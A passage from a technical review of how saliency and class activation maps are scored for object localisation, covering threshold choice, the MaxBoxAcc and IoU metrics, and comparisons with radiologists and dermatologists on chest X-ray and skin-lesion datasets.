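$$\text{MaxBoxAccV2}=\frac{1}{3}\sum_{\delta\in\{0.3,\,0.5,\,0.7\}}\max_{\tau}\,\text{BoxAccV2}(\tau,\delta)$$

BoxAccV2 uses the best τ for each δ. It also draws a box around every connected region, not just the largest, and counts a success if any of these boxes matches an annotated one. This helps when the object is small, but a map that splits into ten regions gets ten chances to match.

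For datasets with outlined objects, the researchers use pixel average precision (PxAP). They put the pixels of all test images together, compute precision and recall at a series of falling thresholds $\tau_l$, and add up

$$\text{PxAP}=\sum_l \text{PxPrec}(\tau_l)\,\big(\text{PxRec}(\tau_l)-\text{PxRec}(\tau_{l-1})\big)$$

Large objects count for more, as they do with pooled IoU, so in the journal version Choe and colleagues compute the value for each class and average over classes. A method with maps like A would score the same as one with maps like B on all of these measures.

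### What was left of the progress

Choe and colleagues then gave every method the same amount of annotated data for tuning. They split each dataset into training images with labels only, held-out images with annotations for choosing settings, and test images for the final score. For ImageNet, they drew 18,532 new boxes on 10,000 held-out photographs. For the bird dataset, they collected 1,000 new photographs from Flickr. A third dataset, taken from OpenImages, has outlines of objects from 100 classes and includes 2,500 held-out images. They trained each method with 30 random settings on each of three network designs and kept the settings that worked best on the held-out images. However, they used the threshold τ that scored best on the test images.

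The table gives CAM's scores, averaged over the three networks, and the other methods' differences from CAM in percentage points. The scores are MaxBoxAcc for ImageNet and the birds, and PxAP for OpenImages. The last column uses MaxBoxAccV2 instead of MaxBoxAcc, and its networks come from the end of training instead of the point at which they located objects best.

| Method | ImageNet | Birds | OpenImages | Mean | Mean, revised |
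|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 63.5 | 68.8 | 59.1 | 63.8 | 61.2 |
| Hide-and-Seek | −0.1 | +1.9 | −1.3 | +0.2 | −1.0 |
| ACoL | −1.4 | −0.6 | −0.7 | −0.9 | −2.0 |
| SPG | 0.0 | −2.8 | −0.5 | −1.1 | −1.6 |
| ADL | −1.4 | +2.0 | −0.9 | −0.1 | −1.3 |
| CutMix | +0.3 | −0.4 | +0.4 | +0.1 | −0.3 |

The best of the five methods was 0.2 points ahead of CAM on average, and under the revised scoring all five were behind. Thresholds explain only part of the change, because Choe and colleagues also gave every method the same training schedule. With one network on the birds, this cut ADL's older score, the share of images with both the class and the box correct, from a published 52.4 per cent to 39.2. In the journal version, Hide-and-Seek and ACoL also classified images better than CAM, by 2.8 and 2.3 points. Better classification raises the older score even if the boxes don't improve.

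A blob in the centre of every image, which needs no network, reached a MaxBoxAcc of 59.7 per cent on the birds, only nine points below CAM. The 5.5 per cent that Zhou and colleagues gave as chance was therefore a very low baseline for photographs in which the bird is usually near the middle. The researchers also trained a network directly on the held-out annotations, and about five boxes per species were enough for it to reach 92.0 per cent on the birds. Anyone who has boxes for choosing the settings would do better to train on them.

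Progress was still possible despite the audit's results. MinMaxCAM, which Wang and colleagues tuned on the same held-out images, changes only the weights that combine the channels. One training term shrinks the map towards what images of a class have in common, and another enlarges it. With the VGG network, it beat CAM on the birds by 12.8 points in MaxBoxAcc and 6.5 in MaxBoxAccV2. On ImageNet the gains were 3.5 and 2.2.

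The journal version also tests attribution methods designed to explain predictions, using the same trained networks as for CAM. Choe and colleagues first blurred the maps heavily because blurring raised the score on held-out images. On OpenImages, CAM reached a mean PxAP of 60.5, Integrated Gradients 57.5 and plain input gradients 54.8. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over noisy copies of the image, scored 44.4, below the centred blob's 46.7. These scores rank the methods by how well they find objects, not by how faithful they are.

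### Choosing the threshold without the test boxes

MaxBoxAcc scores every method at its best τ, which can't be found without annotated test images. Murtaza, Belharbi and colleagues (2024), in *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, measured how much this matters for eight methods, including CAM. They selected the networks on held-out images with real boxes, then compared test accuracy at the τ that was best on the test images with test accuracy at the τ that was best on the held-out ones. On the birds, CAM fell from 70.4 to 69.2 per cent and ADL from 75.8 to 72.7. On ImageNet, CAM lost only 0.2 points. Tuning on the test images therefore gives only a small advantage when a researcher could tune on similar annotated images instead.

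The gap between the score at the best test threshold and the score at a threshold chosen on held-out images is much larger without good annotations. Murtaza and colleagues replaced the held-out boxes with boxes generated by software. The boxes from Selective Search, an older program that groups similar pixels, had a mean IoU of only 0.40 with the real boxes on the birds. When these boxes were used to select the networks, SAT, a transformer-based method from 2023, scored 91.3 per cent at the best test threshold but 28.0 per cent at the threshold that worked best on the Selective Search boxes.

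Better substitutes avoided the collapse. Boxes from a region proposal network had a mean IoU of 0.71 with the real ones, and thresholds chosen on them gave SAT 91.7 per cent, but the network had been trained on hand-drawn boxes from other datasets. Boxes derived from CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, gave 89.9 per cent without using any hand-drawn boxes.

### What a pass mark hides

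MaxBoxAcc counts a box with an IoU of 0.501 as a success, the same as one with 0.9999, and counts 0.499 as a failure, the same as 0.01. To show how much information this loses, Murtaza and colleagues contrast the MaxBoxAcc of 98.45 per cent that SAT's developers reported on the birds with a mean IoU of 73.12 per cent. Those two figures come from different runs, so it is fairer to use the MaxBoxAcc from Murtaza and colleagues' own run, which was 92.14 per cent. Their tables give a mean IoU of 73.67 per cent.

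The 92 is the percentage of images with a correct box and the 73 is an average overlap, so the gap between them is not in itself a sign of exaggeration. If every box had an IoU of 0.73, MaxBoxAcc would be 100 per cent. But a benchmark can look almost solved by MaxBoxAcc while the boxes still fit loosely, and the choice of metric can change the ranking of methods. On ImageNet, Hide-and-Seek had a slightly lower MaxBoxAcc than CAM (63.8 against 64.1 per cent) but a higher mean IoU (58.5 against 57.9).

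Stricter match thresholds make the looseness visible. Yang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Pro2SAM*, give these results on the birds for SAT, for TokenCut, which splits a graph of image patches into object and background, and for their own method:

| Method | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.7 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | 94.9 | 58.6 | 2.0 |
| TokenCut | 92.9 | 75.2 | 26.0 |
| Pro2SAM | 95.7 | 86.4 | 48.4 |

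SAT scores higher than TokenCut at an IoU threshold of 0.5 but much lower at 0.7 and 0.9. To pass at 0.9, a square box inside a 100 × 100 pixel annotation must measure at least 95 × 95 pixels, so a strip a few pixels wide can determine whether it passes.

Yang and colleagues call the average of their three columns MaxBoxAccV2, although the original definition uses match thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. Their averages will therefore be lower than the original would give for the same boxes. In another table, they list SAT at 98.2 per cent for the same birds and δ of 0.5. SAT now has four reported values at this threshold, including 98.45 from its developers and 92.1 from Murtaza and colleagues.

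### Localisation papers in 2025 and 2026

The audit only partly changed practice. *Learning from Synthetic Data via Provenance-Based Input Gradient Guidance* (2026) uses the code of Choe and colleagues, reports results separately for δ = 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and marks results whose trend is inconsistent across the three values. *TeD-Loc* (2025) still defines all its localisation scores at 0.5. *Region-CAM* (2025) compares four methods across thresholds, and the same method scores highest at every threshold. *CLARiTy* (2025), on chest X-rays, cites the audit as its reason for fitting thresholds on annotated validation images.

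Fixed cut-offs are still in use. *A multi-weight self-matching visual explanation for cnns on sar images* (2025) draws boxes on radar images at 45 per cent of the maximum. In its example, a cut-off of 30 per cent gave a box with too much background. The best of three cut-offs varied from image to image.

The rule that turns the highlighted region into a box can matter as much as τ. *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (2026) compares a box around the largest connected region with a box around everything above the threshold. The second box was 1.31 times as large as the first for CAM, but 4.74 times as large for the paper's own method, whose maps have several separate peaks. Switching only this rule changed the localisation score by 0.012 to 0.021 for CAM-type maps and by 0.216 for a concentrated map.

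Sabaghi and Oramas (2026), in *TriLite*, had the same problem with birds partly hidden by branches. Their maps leave out the branches, so the highlighted bird is split into pieces and the box covers only part of it. Drawing one box around all the pieces raised the score by 0.7 points, but they left this change out of their main results to keep the comparison with earlier methods fair.

TriLite's main results are 98.5 per cent on the birds and 77.9 per cent on ImageNet at δ = 0.5, and a PxAP of 73.3 on OpenImages. The comparison table lists CAM with a VGG network at 55.1 per cent on the birds, but Choe and colleagues had measured 71.1 per cent for that combination at its best threshold. Against that figure, TriLite's lead is 27 points instead of 43, which is still large.

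The new maps no longer come from the classifier's decision, so these high scores don't show that attribution maps have become better at finding objects. Sabaghi and Oramas train a separate branch to locate the object, and its map is the same whatever class the network predicts. Pro2SAM selects from masks proposed by the Segment Anything Model, which was trained on more than a billion masks, and a different network predicts the species. If that network misclassified a tern as a gull, Pro2SAM's outline of the bird would not show why.

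## Chest X-rays and the comparison with radiologists

Radiologists often disagree about where a haze in the lung ends, whereas people rarely disagree about the outline of a bird in a photograph. An IoU of 0.5 with one radiologist's outline might therefore be a poor result, or it might be about what another radiologist would achieve. Scoring a second set of expert outlines against the first shows which is the case.

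*CheXlocalize*, a public dataset from Stanford's centre for artificial intelligence in medicine and imaging (AIMI), uses the validation and test images of CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 chest X-rays. Two radiologists with 18 and 27 years of experience outlined ten findings on 234 validation images and 668 test images, and their outlines are the expert masks. The findings range from enlarged hearts to small lung lesions and include "support devices" such as pacemakers and tubes. Three other radiologists outlined the same findings on the test images and marked the most representative point of each. Their agreement with the masks is the human benchmark.

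In 2022, the team behind the dataset used this benchmark to compare seven attribution methods. They ran Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and Integrated Gradients on three network designs (DenseNet121, ResNet152 and Inception-v4). They ran occlusion, Eigen-CAM, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation only on DenseNet121. The last two methods pass the prediction back through the network layer by layer. Grad-CAM on DenseNet121 generally did best, so the team used that combination for the main comparison with the radiologists.

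### From heatmap to outline

The team enlarged each map to the size of the X-ray, rescaled it to run from 0 to 1 and binarised it with Otsu's method, which sets the threshold from the map's own values. They then repeated the scoring using, for each finding, the threshold with the highest mean IoU on the validation images. They also measured the validation IoU at thresholds from 0.2 to 0.8. The comparison with the radiologists did not differ significantly between Otsu's method and the tuned thresholds.

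A badly chosen τ is therefore unlikely to explain the gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists. But thresholds can still matter on chest X-rays. *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (Qiu, 2026) found that on ChestX-ray14, an older collection with boxes around the findings, changing the threshold could move a score by more than most published differences between methods.

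Other choices by the CheXlocalize team affected the scores. Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation produce speckled maps, so the team smoothed them before computing IoU. They chose the width of the smoothing window on the validation images, with widths from 50 to 100 pixels depending on the method and network. They did not smooth the maps for the hit rate, which uses only the highest-valued pixel, so the IoU and hit rate for Integrated Gradients come from different versions of its map.

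The team also averaged the maps of many trained networks. When they used only the best single network for each finding, the IoU was lower on all ten findings and the hit rate was lower on six. A hospital that ran one network would probably get worse maps than the main results suggest.

Finally, the main results cover only cases that have both an expert mask and a highlighted region. The team had told the benchmark radiologists which findings were present, while the networks had to detect them, so it excluded the other cases to avoid penalising the maps for detection errors. As a result, highlighting a region for an absent finding does not lower a map's score in these results.

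In *MedicalPatchNet*, Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of this choice on the same test images, using a threshold tuned for each finding on the validation set. Their network cuts an X-ray into 64 patches, scores each patch separately and averages the scores, so the patch scores can serve as its map. They also tried multiplying these scores by the predicted probability of the finding. The other three methods in the table explain a conventional network, EfficientNetV2-S.

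| Method | Mean IoU, true positives only | Mean IoU, with false positives and false negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.238 | 0.054 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.227 | 0.052 |
| Eigen-CAM | 0.215 | 0.049 |
| Patch scores × probability | 0.168 | 0.069 |
| Patch scores | 0.164 | 0.056 |

A true positive here is a case with both an expert mask and a highlighted region. A false positive has only a highlighted region and a false negative has only a mask, so both have an IoU of 0. Including these cases reduces Grad-CAM's score to 23 per cent of its former value and that of the probability-weighted patch scores to 41 per cent, which moves the patch scores from fourth place to first. They move up because fewer of their cases count as zero, not because their regions fit the outlines any better than before.

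Wienholt and colleagues consider the wider average more relevant to clinical use, because doctors most need reliable visual feedback when the network is wrong. However, if a network wrongly reports a collapsed lung because it detected a chest tube, a map that highlights the tube would give the doctor that feedback. This map counts as 0 in the wider average, while a blank map would not lower the average.

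### Where Grad-CAM fell short

The CheXlocalize team found that Grad-CAM's mean IoU across the ten findings was, in relative terms, 24.0 per cent lower than the radiologists', with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 18.2 to 29.6. Its hit rate was 29.4 per cent lower, also in relative terms. The radiologists' points fell inside the masks in 81 per cent of cases, averaged over the findings, so Grad-CAM's hit rate was about 57 per cent.

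The gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists varied widely by finding. Grad-CAM's IoU was 76.2 per cent below the radiologists' for lung lesions but 128.1 per cent above it for consolidation, where fluid or other material fills the air spaces of the lung. Grad-CAM was significantly worse than the radiologists on five findings by IoU and seven by hit rate. It was significantly better on consolidation and atelectasis (a partial collapse of the lung) by IoU, but on no finding by hit rate.

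The team and a radiologist reviewed the highlighted regions and found that they were often much larger than the experts' outlines and crossed clear anatomical boundaries. If a finding appeared in several places, the map often covered them all with one blob. Grad-CAM's grid had 14 × 14 cells and the X-rays were usually about 2,000 pixels wide, so each cell covered about 143 pixels in each direction.

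Qiu measured a similar excess on ChestX-ray14, where the median Grad-CAM box was 2.8 times the size of the radiologist's box and the median class activation mapping box was 5.9 times as large. Boxes of those sizes can't have an IoU above 0.36 and 0.17 respectively, however well they are centred.

The network detected support devices well, but its Grad-CAM maps overlapped little with the expert annotations. Its AUROC for devices was 0.969, so it gave a random X-ray with a device a higher score than a random one without in about 97 per cent of comparisons. But Grad-CAM's mean IoU was only 0.163 and its hit rate 0.355. Part of the reason is probably that some devices, such as catheters, are narrow compared with the map's cells. If a catheter is 15 pixels wide and the map highlights every cell it runs through, the IoU is only about 0.10.

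To study size and shape more generally, the team drew the smallest possible rectangle around each expert outline. They defined elongation as the rectangle's long side divided by its short side, and irrectangularity as the share of the rectangle that the outline left empty. They rescaled each property to run from 0 to 1 within each finding, then fitted a separate linear regression for each one:

| Property of the finding | Change in IoU from lowest to highest value |
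|---|---|
| Size | +0.566 |
| Elongation | −0.425 |
| Irrectangularity | −0.256 |
| Number of separate areas | −0.115, not significant |

Each regression used only one property, so the regressions can't separate the effect of thinness from that of small size. Some of the size effect also comes from the IoU formula, because the same error at the edge lowers the score more when the region is small. But the same is true of the radiologists' outlines, and Grad-CAM's shortfall against them also depended on size, elongation and irrectangularity, so the formula probably doesn't explain the whole effect.

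### Agreement between experts as the reference

Of the ten findings, the radiologists agreed most on cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), with a mean IoU of 0.720. When two outlines of equal size have that IoU, the overlap covers 84 per cent of each.

A map that scored 0.60 on cardiomegaly would reach 83 per cent of the experts' score of 0.72, even though it would be well short of a perfect 1. A map that scored above 0.72 would match these two radiologists' outlines more closely than other radiologists do, but it would not necessarily show the disease more accurately.

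The hit rates help show what the radiologists disagreed about. For cardiomegaly, 97 per cent of the benchmark points fell inside the mask, so the disagreement was mainly about the exact outline. For consolidation, only 51 per cent did, so the radiologists often disagreed about the location too. The CheXlocalize team suggest that findings can be hard to tell apart without clinical context, and that radiologists in different institutions and countries may learn to read X-rays differently (the three benchmark radiologists were certified in Vietnam). The team recommend reporting the hit rate alongside IoU, because two radiologists can identify the same finding but outline it differently.

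Low agreement also explains how Grad-CAM could beat the radiologists on consolidation. Suppose the mask covers a hazy area of 1,000 pixels and another radiologist outlines only its dense core of 300 pixels, for an IoU of 0.30. A Grad-CAM blob of 1,200 pixels that covers 700 pixels of the hazy area has an IoU of 700/1,500, or 0.47. The blob scores higher than the radiologist's outline, which is entirely inside the hazy area, even though 500 of the blob's pixels are outside it.

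The human benchmark is therefore a reference point, not an upper limit. Expressing a score as a percentage of the benchmark can also make small differences look large. If the experts' IoU were 0.10, a map with an IoU of 0.23 would score 130 per cent higher but would still overlap little with the mask.

The radiologist benchmark depends on which cases a study includes and how it averages them. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two networks on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and tested them on CheXlocalize. The radiologists' hit rate was 0.888 on 520 outlined findings in frontal X-rays, but it is 0.814 as a mean over all ten types of finding, which gives a rare type as much weight as a common one. Grad-CAM's hit rate on the 520 findings was 0.575 for a DenseNet-121 and 0.381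 for a vision transformer, a newer design that processes an image as a sequence of patches.

Some findings are nearly always in the same place, like the birds near the middle of their photographs. Qiu tested how much this helps a map's score by moving each predicted box without changing its size. He shifted the box, placed it at random or centred it in the image, and used whichever of these scored best as the control. On ChestX-ray14, such a control passed the loosest test for every case of cardiomegaly.

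On CheXlocalize, class activation mapping and Grad-CAM beat the control on two of eight findings. The three benchmark radiologists did so on four to seven, depending on the radiologist and the measure. Experts can therefore pass the test, but not for every finding. Some findings have very few cases. For example, only 10 of the frontal X-rays that Chapagai and colleagues used showed a lung lesion. Failing to beat the control therefore doesn't prove that a map is independent of the image.

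Researchers now also use the benchmark for systems that don't produce attribution maps. *Beyond Diagnosis* (2025) compares multimodal language models, which take both text and images, with the radiologists and the Grad-CAM results on the CheXlocalize test set. This tests whether the models can locate a finding, but the location a model gives may not be what led to its diagnosis.

### The network or the explanation method?

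When a map misses the expert's outline, either the network or the explanation method could be at fault. The CheXlocalize team illustrate this with two networks that both classify perfectly. One uses the relevant part of the image and the other relies on something that merely accompanies the disease. They also imagine two explanation methods, one that shows what a network used and one that doesn't. There are three ways to get poor overlap:

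| Network | Explanation method | What the map shows |
|---|---|---|
| Relies on something else | Accurate | The real problem |
| Uses the relevant area | Inaccurate | A problem that doesn't exist |
| Relies on something else | Inaccurate | Neither the disease nor the real problem |

IoU can't distinguish these cases, and neither can accuracy, because both networks are always right. The team worries most about an inaccurate map of a sound network, which could lead a hospital to reject a network that works. They conclude that nobody should use these maps to judge whether a network uses the right part of the X-ray.

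The effusion network that recognises drainage tubes was an invented example of an accurate map with poor overlap. Wienholt and colleagues show what is probably a real one. Their networks reported a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, that was not there, and the maps from all four explanation methods pointed to a chest tube. Here the network is the likely culprit, especially since one of the maps came from the patch-based network, where a patch can affect the prediction only through its own score. With 64 patches and a score $z_i$ for each, the score for the whole image is

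$$Z = \frac{1}{64}\sum_{i=1}^{64} z_i$$

This design removes most of the doubt about the explanation method, because the map is a breakdown of the prediction. The map still doesn't show which detail within a patch mattered. Wienholt and colleagues' network classified the ten findings about as well as the conventional network, with a mean AUROC of 0.907 against 0.908. Yet the highest patch score fell inside the mask in only 48.5 per cent of cases on average, and in 27 per cent for cardiomegaly.

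The researchers point out that radiologists outline the whole enlarged heart, while a network may need only its edges to recognise cardiomegaly. The hit rate for this condition might then be low even if the network and the map are both good, because the mask would show where the heart is rather than which parts of it reveal the enlargement. The CheXlocalize team assumes that a sound network uses the area the experts outlined, so its argument leaves out this possibility.

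Most networks can't be broken down like this, but comparing several explanation methods on one network can give a hint. For each map, Chapagai and colleagues divided the share of attribution inside the chest by the chest's share of the image. For the vision transformer, the ratios from LIME agreed fairly well with those from SHAP, which estimates each pixel's average contribution to the prediction. The rank correlation between them was 0.51 to 0.62, depending on the hospital. Grad-CAM's ratios had a correlation of only 0.08 to 0.22 with those from either method.

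The researchers therefore regard Grad-CAM as a weak method for this transformer, so its hit rate of 0.381 may reflect the map more than the network. But LIME and SHAP could agree and both be wrong. Settling this requires changing the input and measuring how the prediction changes.

### Confidence and wrong predictions

The CheXlocalize team found that overlap rose with the network's confidence and suggested that maps might be safer to use when the network is confident that a finding is present. Across 2,365 cases, the rank correlation between confidence and IoU was 0.285. Part of this correlation arose because, for this analysis, the team emptied the highlighted region whenever the predicted probability fell below a cut-off, which gave less confident predictions an IoU of 0 if the finding was present. When they used the hit rate instead, without this step, they found a positive correlation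 for only four of the ten findings.

Chapagai and colleagues studied the reverse question of whether a map can reveal that a prediction is wrong. They took every finding that their networks reported at the NIH, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. They then measured how often a correct report had a higher value than a wrong one, using either the concentration of the map on the chest or the network's confidence. A coin toss would give 50 per cent. The results for DenseNet-121 were:

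| Site | Concentration on the chest | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 48% | 65% |
| Stanford | 49% | 61% |
| Hanoi | 62% | 69% |

Confidence was more informative at all three sites. The researchers then combined it with the network's consistency between an X-ray and its mirror image, and tested whether adding the map's concentration helped. When they fitted the combination at the NIH, they could rule out a gain of more than about one percentage point at any site. In Hanoi, the addition made error detection worse, because more concentrated maps were associated with slightly more errors at the NIH but fewer in Hanoi.

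Their measure covers the whole chest and is much coarser than IoU with an outlined lesion. But a hospital couldn't compute that IoU for a new patient, because it would have no outline. The result is also easy to explain, because strong evidence for a false effusion usually lies in the chest, as it does for a real one. For this DenseNet-121, Grad-CAM reduces to class activation mapping, so the map and the confidence are computed from the same numbers.

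### Melanoma and named features

Agreement between experts can also serve as a reference for explanations in words. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, built a system that detects named features in close-up photographs of skin, such as grey patterns or black dots near the edge of a mole. It diagnoses melanoma if it detects at least two melanoma features. Fourteen dermatologists had labelled these features in 3,611 images and marked where they saw them.

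In the first part of a study, 116 clinicians diagnosed moles without help, chose features from the same list and marked the regions that supported their choice. The researchers compared the clinicians' features with the system's using the Dice coefficient. If a clinician names two features and the system names three, and they have one in common, the score is 2/(2 + 3), or 0.40.

The mean overlap between the system and a clinician was 0.27, over 1,089 comparisons. Between two clinicians who had seen the same image, it was 0.28, over 5,165 pairs. On average, the system's explanations overlapped with a clinician's about as much as another clinician's did. Without the second figure, the 0.27 might have suggested that the system's explanations were poor.

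The match in averages is weaker evidence than it seems, because the median was close to zero in both comparisons. The two sets had almost nothing in common in at least half of the pairs, so the averages come almost entirely from the rest. The overlap also depended heavily on the diagnosis. It averaged 0.46 when the system and the clinician both diagnosed melanoma and 0.23 when both diagnosed a harmless mole. These figures imply an average below 0.1 in the remaining 218 comparisons, where they disagreed about the diagnosis.

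The low figure for harmless moles was partly due to one annotator, a dermatologist who had labelled most of them "melanoma simulator", meaning a mole that looks like a melanoma. The system learned to give that reason most often for harmless moles, but many participants disagreed with it.

Chanda and colleagues also compared the regions that the clinicians had marked with the system's Grad-CAM maps. They used a soft version of the Dice coefficient, which needs no threshold. If $a_i$ is the value of the map at pixel $i$, $b_i$ is the value of the clinician's mask and $\epsilon$ is a small constant,

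$$\text{Dice}_{\text{soft}}=\frac{2\sum_i a_i b_i+\epsilon}{\sum_i a_i+\sum_i b_i+\epsilon}$$

This score still depends on how the map is scaled. A map that is 1 throughout the clinician's region and 0 elsewhere scores 1. If the value inside the region is 0.5, the score falls to 0.67, even though the map highlights the same pixels. The formula that converts Dice to IoU therefore doesn't apply, and these scores aren't comparable with the IoU values from CheXlocalize.

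The mean soft Dice was 0.48 for the system and 0.39 for an ordinary network trained only on the diagnoses. The system had an advantage because its training rewarded a high Dice coefficient between its Grad-CAM maps and the dermatologists' regions. The researchers gave this goal ten times the weight of recognising the features. The higher score on new images shows that the training worked and carried over to other clinicians' markings. Unlike in the comparison of named features, there is no figure for agreement between clinicians, so we can't tell whether 0.48 is close to what a second dermatologist would achieve.

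## Skin lesions, the best threshold and the average over thresholds

A soft Dice coefficient is one way to score a map without choosing a threshold. Researchers who study skin lesions have instead searched for the threshold with the highest IoU or averaged IoU over many thresholds.

### Eleven thresholds and five features

In *On the overlap between Grad-CAM saliency maps and explainable visual features*, Nunnari, Kadir and Sonntag (2021) searched for the best threshold on dermoscopy images, which are close-up photographs of the skin taken through a magnifying lens. The International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) had published a set of these images with masks for five features that can be signs of melanoma: globules (round clumps of pigment), streaks, pigment network (a brown mesh), negative network (a pale mesh on a darker background) and milia-like cysts (small white dots). The researchers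 started with 2,386 images, of which 1,963 show at least one feature.

The researchers trained two networks, VGG16 and ResNet50, to distinguish eight kinds of lesion. They computed a Grad-CAM map for the class that each network predicted, with 24 × 24 cells for VGG16 and 8 × 8 for ResNet50. They then rescaled each map to run from 0 to 1, binarised it at eleven thresholds and compared the results with the mask for each feature and with the union of all five. For one melanoma, the IoU with the union was:

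| τ | VGG16 | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.064 | 0.064 |
| 0.1 | 0.150 | 0.104 |
| 0.2 | 0.171 | 0.156 |
| 0.3 | 0.189 | 0.174 |
| 0.4 | 0.221 | 0.174 |
| 0.5 | 0.242 | 0.158 |
| 0.6 | 0.243 | 0.127 |
| 0.7 | 0.216 | 0.101 |
| 0.8 | 0.137 | 0.072 |
| 0.9 | 0.059 | 0.009 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

At τ = 0, every pixel counts as highlighted. The intersection is then the whole mask and the union is the whole image, so the IoU equals *g*, the share of the image that the expert marked. Both networks start at 0.064, whatever their maps look like, because the marked features cover 6.4 per cent of this image. At τ = 1, no pixels are highlighted and the IoU is 0.

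The VGG16 scores barely change between thresholds of 0.5 and 0.6. At an IoU of 0.243, adding pixels raises the score only if more than 0.243/1.243, or about 19.5 per cent, of them lie in the mask. The share was slightly lower for pixels with values between 0.5 and 0.6, even though they were about three times as likely as an average pixel in the image to lie in the mask.

Over the whole collection, these thresholds gave the highest mean IoU:

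| Feature | Images with the feature | Best τ, VGG16 | Mean IoU, VGG16 | Best τ, ResNet50 | Mean IoU, ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Globules | 601 | 0.6 | 0.067 | 0.5 | 0.079 |
| Milia-like cysts | 574 | 0.6 | 0.019 | 0.7 | 0.032 |
| Negative network | 188 | 0.4 | 0.044 | 0.6 | 0.100 |
| Pigment network | 1,502 | 0.5 | 0.141 | 0.3 | 0.133 |
| Streaks | 98 | 0.7 | 0.062 | 0.6 | 0.041 |
| Union of all five | 1,963 | 0.5 | 0.132 | 0.3 | 0.136 |

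The best threshold ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 and differed between the two networks for every feature. If the average scores change as little near their peak as they do for the sample melanoma on VGG16, several thresholds would give almost the same result, and a fixed threshold of 0.5 might not have scored much worse. Nunnari and colleagues conclude that nobody can work out the best threshold in advance and suggest giving dermatologists a control to adjust it.

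The low scores have several possible causes. One is that each image has only one map, which explains the diagnosis, but the researchers compare it with five masks. If a network relied equally on globules and streaks, a good map would highlight both. If the two features had equal areas and did not overlap, even a perfect map would have an IoU of only 0.5 with each.

Cell size also limits the scores. One ResNet50 cell covers 1.6 per cent of the image, so a cyst that filled 0.2 per cent could not score above 0.13. The two networks scored about the same on the union, although the researchers had expected the finer VGG16 maps to overlap better. They suggest that ResNet50's higher accuracy made up for its coarser maps.

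Nunnari and colleagues also compare their results with the best entry in ISIC's 2018 contest for outlining these features, a network trained on expert masks that scored 0.307. They conclude that thresholded Grad-CAM maps, at 0.136, do almost half as well. But the contest pooled the pixels of all images, including those without the feature, whereas they averaged over only the images that had it. Pooling would probably lower the Grad-CAM scores, because rescaling gives every map a peak of 1, and therefore a highlighted region, even when the feature is absent. The 0.136 is also the score for the union of the five features. Averaged over the features separately, ResNet50 scored only 0.077.

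A second experiment tested whether overlap was lower when the network was wrong. For VGG16 at a threshold of 0.5, the mean IoU with the union was 0.135 for melanomas the network recognised and 0.086 for those it missed. The researchers suggest that a doctor who sees a map far from the suspicious features might question the diagnosis. But their test statistic implies that a recognised melanoma had a higher IoU than a missed one in only about 65 per cent of pairs, so low overlap would be a weak warning for an individual patient. The map of a missed melanoma also explains a different class, which could be why it highlights other areas.

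The pattern did not hold for every lesion type and network. For harmless moles, VGG16's maps overlapped slightly more with the features when the network was wrong, and there was no significant difference for ResNet50. The ResNet50 results also use a separate best threshold for each group, from 0.2 to 0.4, so the groups differ in threshold as well as in whether the network was right.

### Choosing the threshold on other images

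Nunnari and colleagues chose their thresholds on the same images they scored, so each mean is the highest that any of the eleven thresholds could give. This probably makes little difference for pigment network, where one threshold was chosen across 1,502 images, but it could matter more for streaks, which had only 98.

Choosing a separate threshold for every image, as Nguezet and colleagues do with brain scans, can inflate scores more than choosing one for the whole dataset. *From Formulas to Protocols* measures the effect with simulated predictions for 300 masks. Predictions that were too large had a mean IoU of 0.535 at the best single threshold for the dataset and 0.574 when each image had its own. The mean for predictions that missed small parts rose only from 0.555 to 0.557, so using separate thresholds reversed the ranking of the two types.

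In *Less is More*, Kondapaneni, Marks and colleagues (2024) chose thresholds on held-out images instead. Their study resembles the work on skin features but uses images of birds. They had 60 photographs of each of five species, with masks for two to four features used in a Cornell Lab of Ornithology guide to tell similar species apart, such as the cedar waxwing's yellow belly.

The researchers chose one of seven thresholds for each combination of method and species. On a scale from 0 to 255, they chose values from 100 to 200 for Grad-CAM (τ between 0.39 and 0.78) and from 25 to 50 for their own method (τ between 0.10 and 0.20). These ranges don't overlap, so no single τ would have suited both methods.

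However, the masks of the test images still influence the score in another way, because each method produces several maps per image and the researchers keep whichever has the highest IoU for each feature. A method with more maps therefore has more chances to match. Concept Relevance Propagation, which makes a separate map for each neuron, had the highest mean IoU with 300 maps per image and did much worse with 10. The researchers' method, which condenses the 300 maps into 10, came second. The researchers acknowledge that supplying more maps would probably raise a score, so they report the number of maps alongside the IoU.

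### Averaging over nineteen thresholds

A map that scores well at its best threshold can score badly at others. In *From Formulas to Protocols*, one type of prediction had fairly accurate outlines but low values throughout. It ranked first of four types by IoU at the best threshold (0.792) but last by average IoU over thresholds (0.333).

In *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Aksoy recommends averaging over thresholds to avoid choosing one. The study uses HAM10000, a public collection of 10,015 dermoscopy images. The expert mask outlines the whole lesion, not particular features inside it.

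A ResNet-18 network trained to distinguish melanoma from other lesions classified 91.75 per cent of the test images correctly. Labelling every image "not melanoma" would score only about three percentage points lower, and the network detected 60 per cent of the melanomas. Aksoy applied seven attribution methods to 500 test images, including all 167 melanomas. The methods were Grad-CAM, LIME, four versions of Integrated Gradients, and XRAI, which combines Integrated Gradients values over whole regions of the image.

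For each map, Aksoy computed the IoU at 19 thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95 and used the scores to approximate the area under the curve:

$$\text{AUC-IoU}=\int_{0.05}^{0.95}\text{IoU}(\tau)\,d\tau$$

The last column below divides this integral by 0.9, the width of the range, to give the average IoU.

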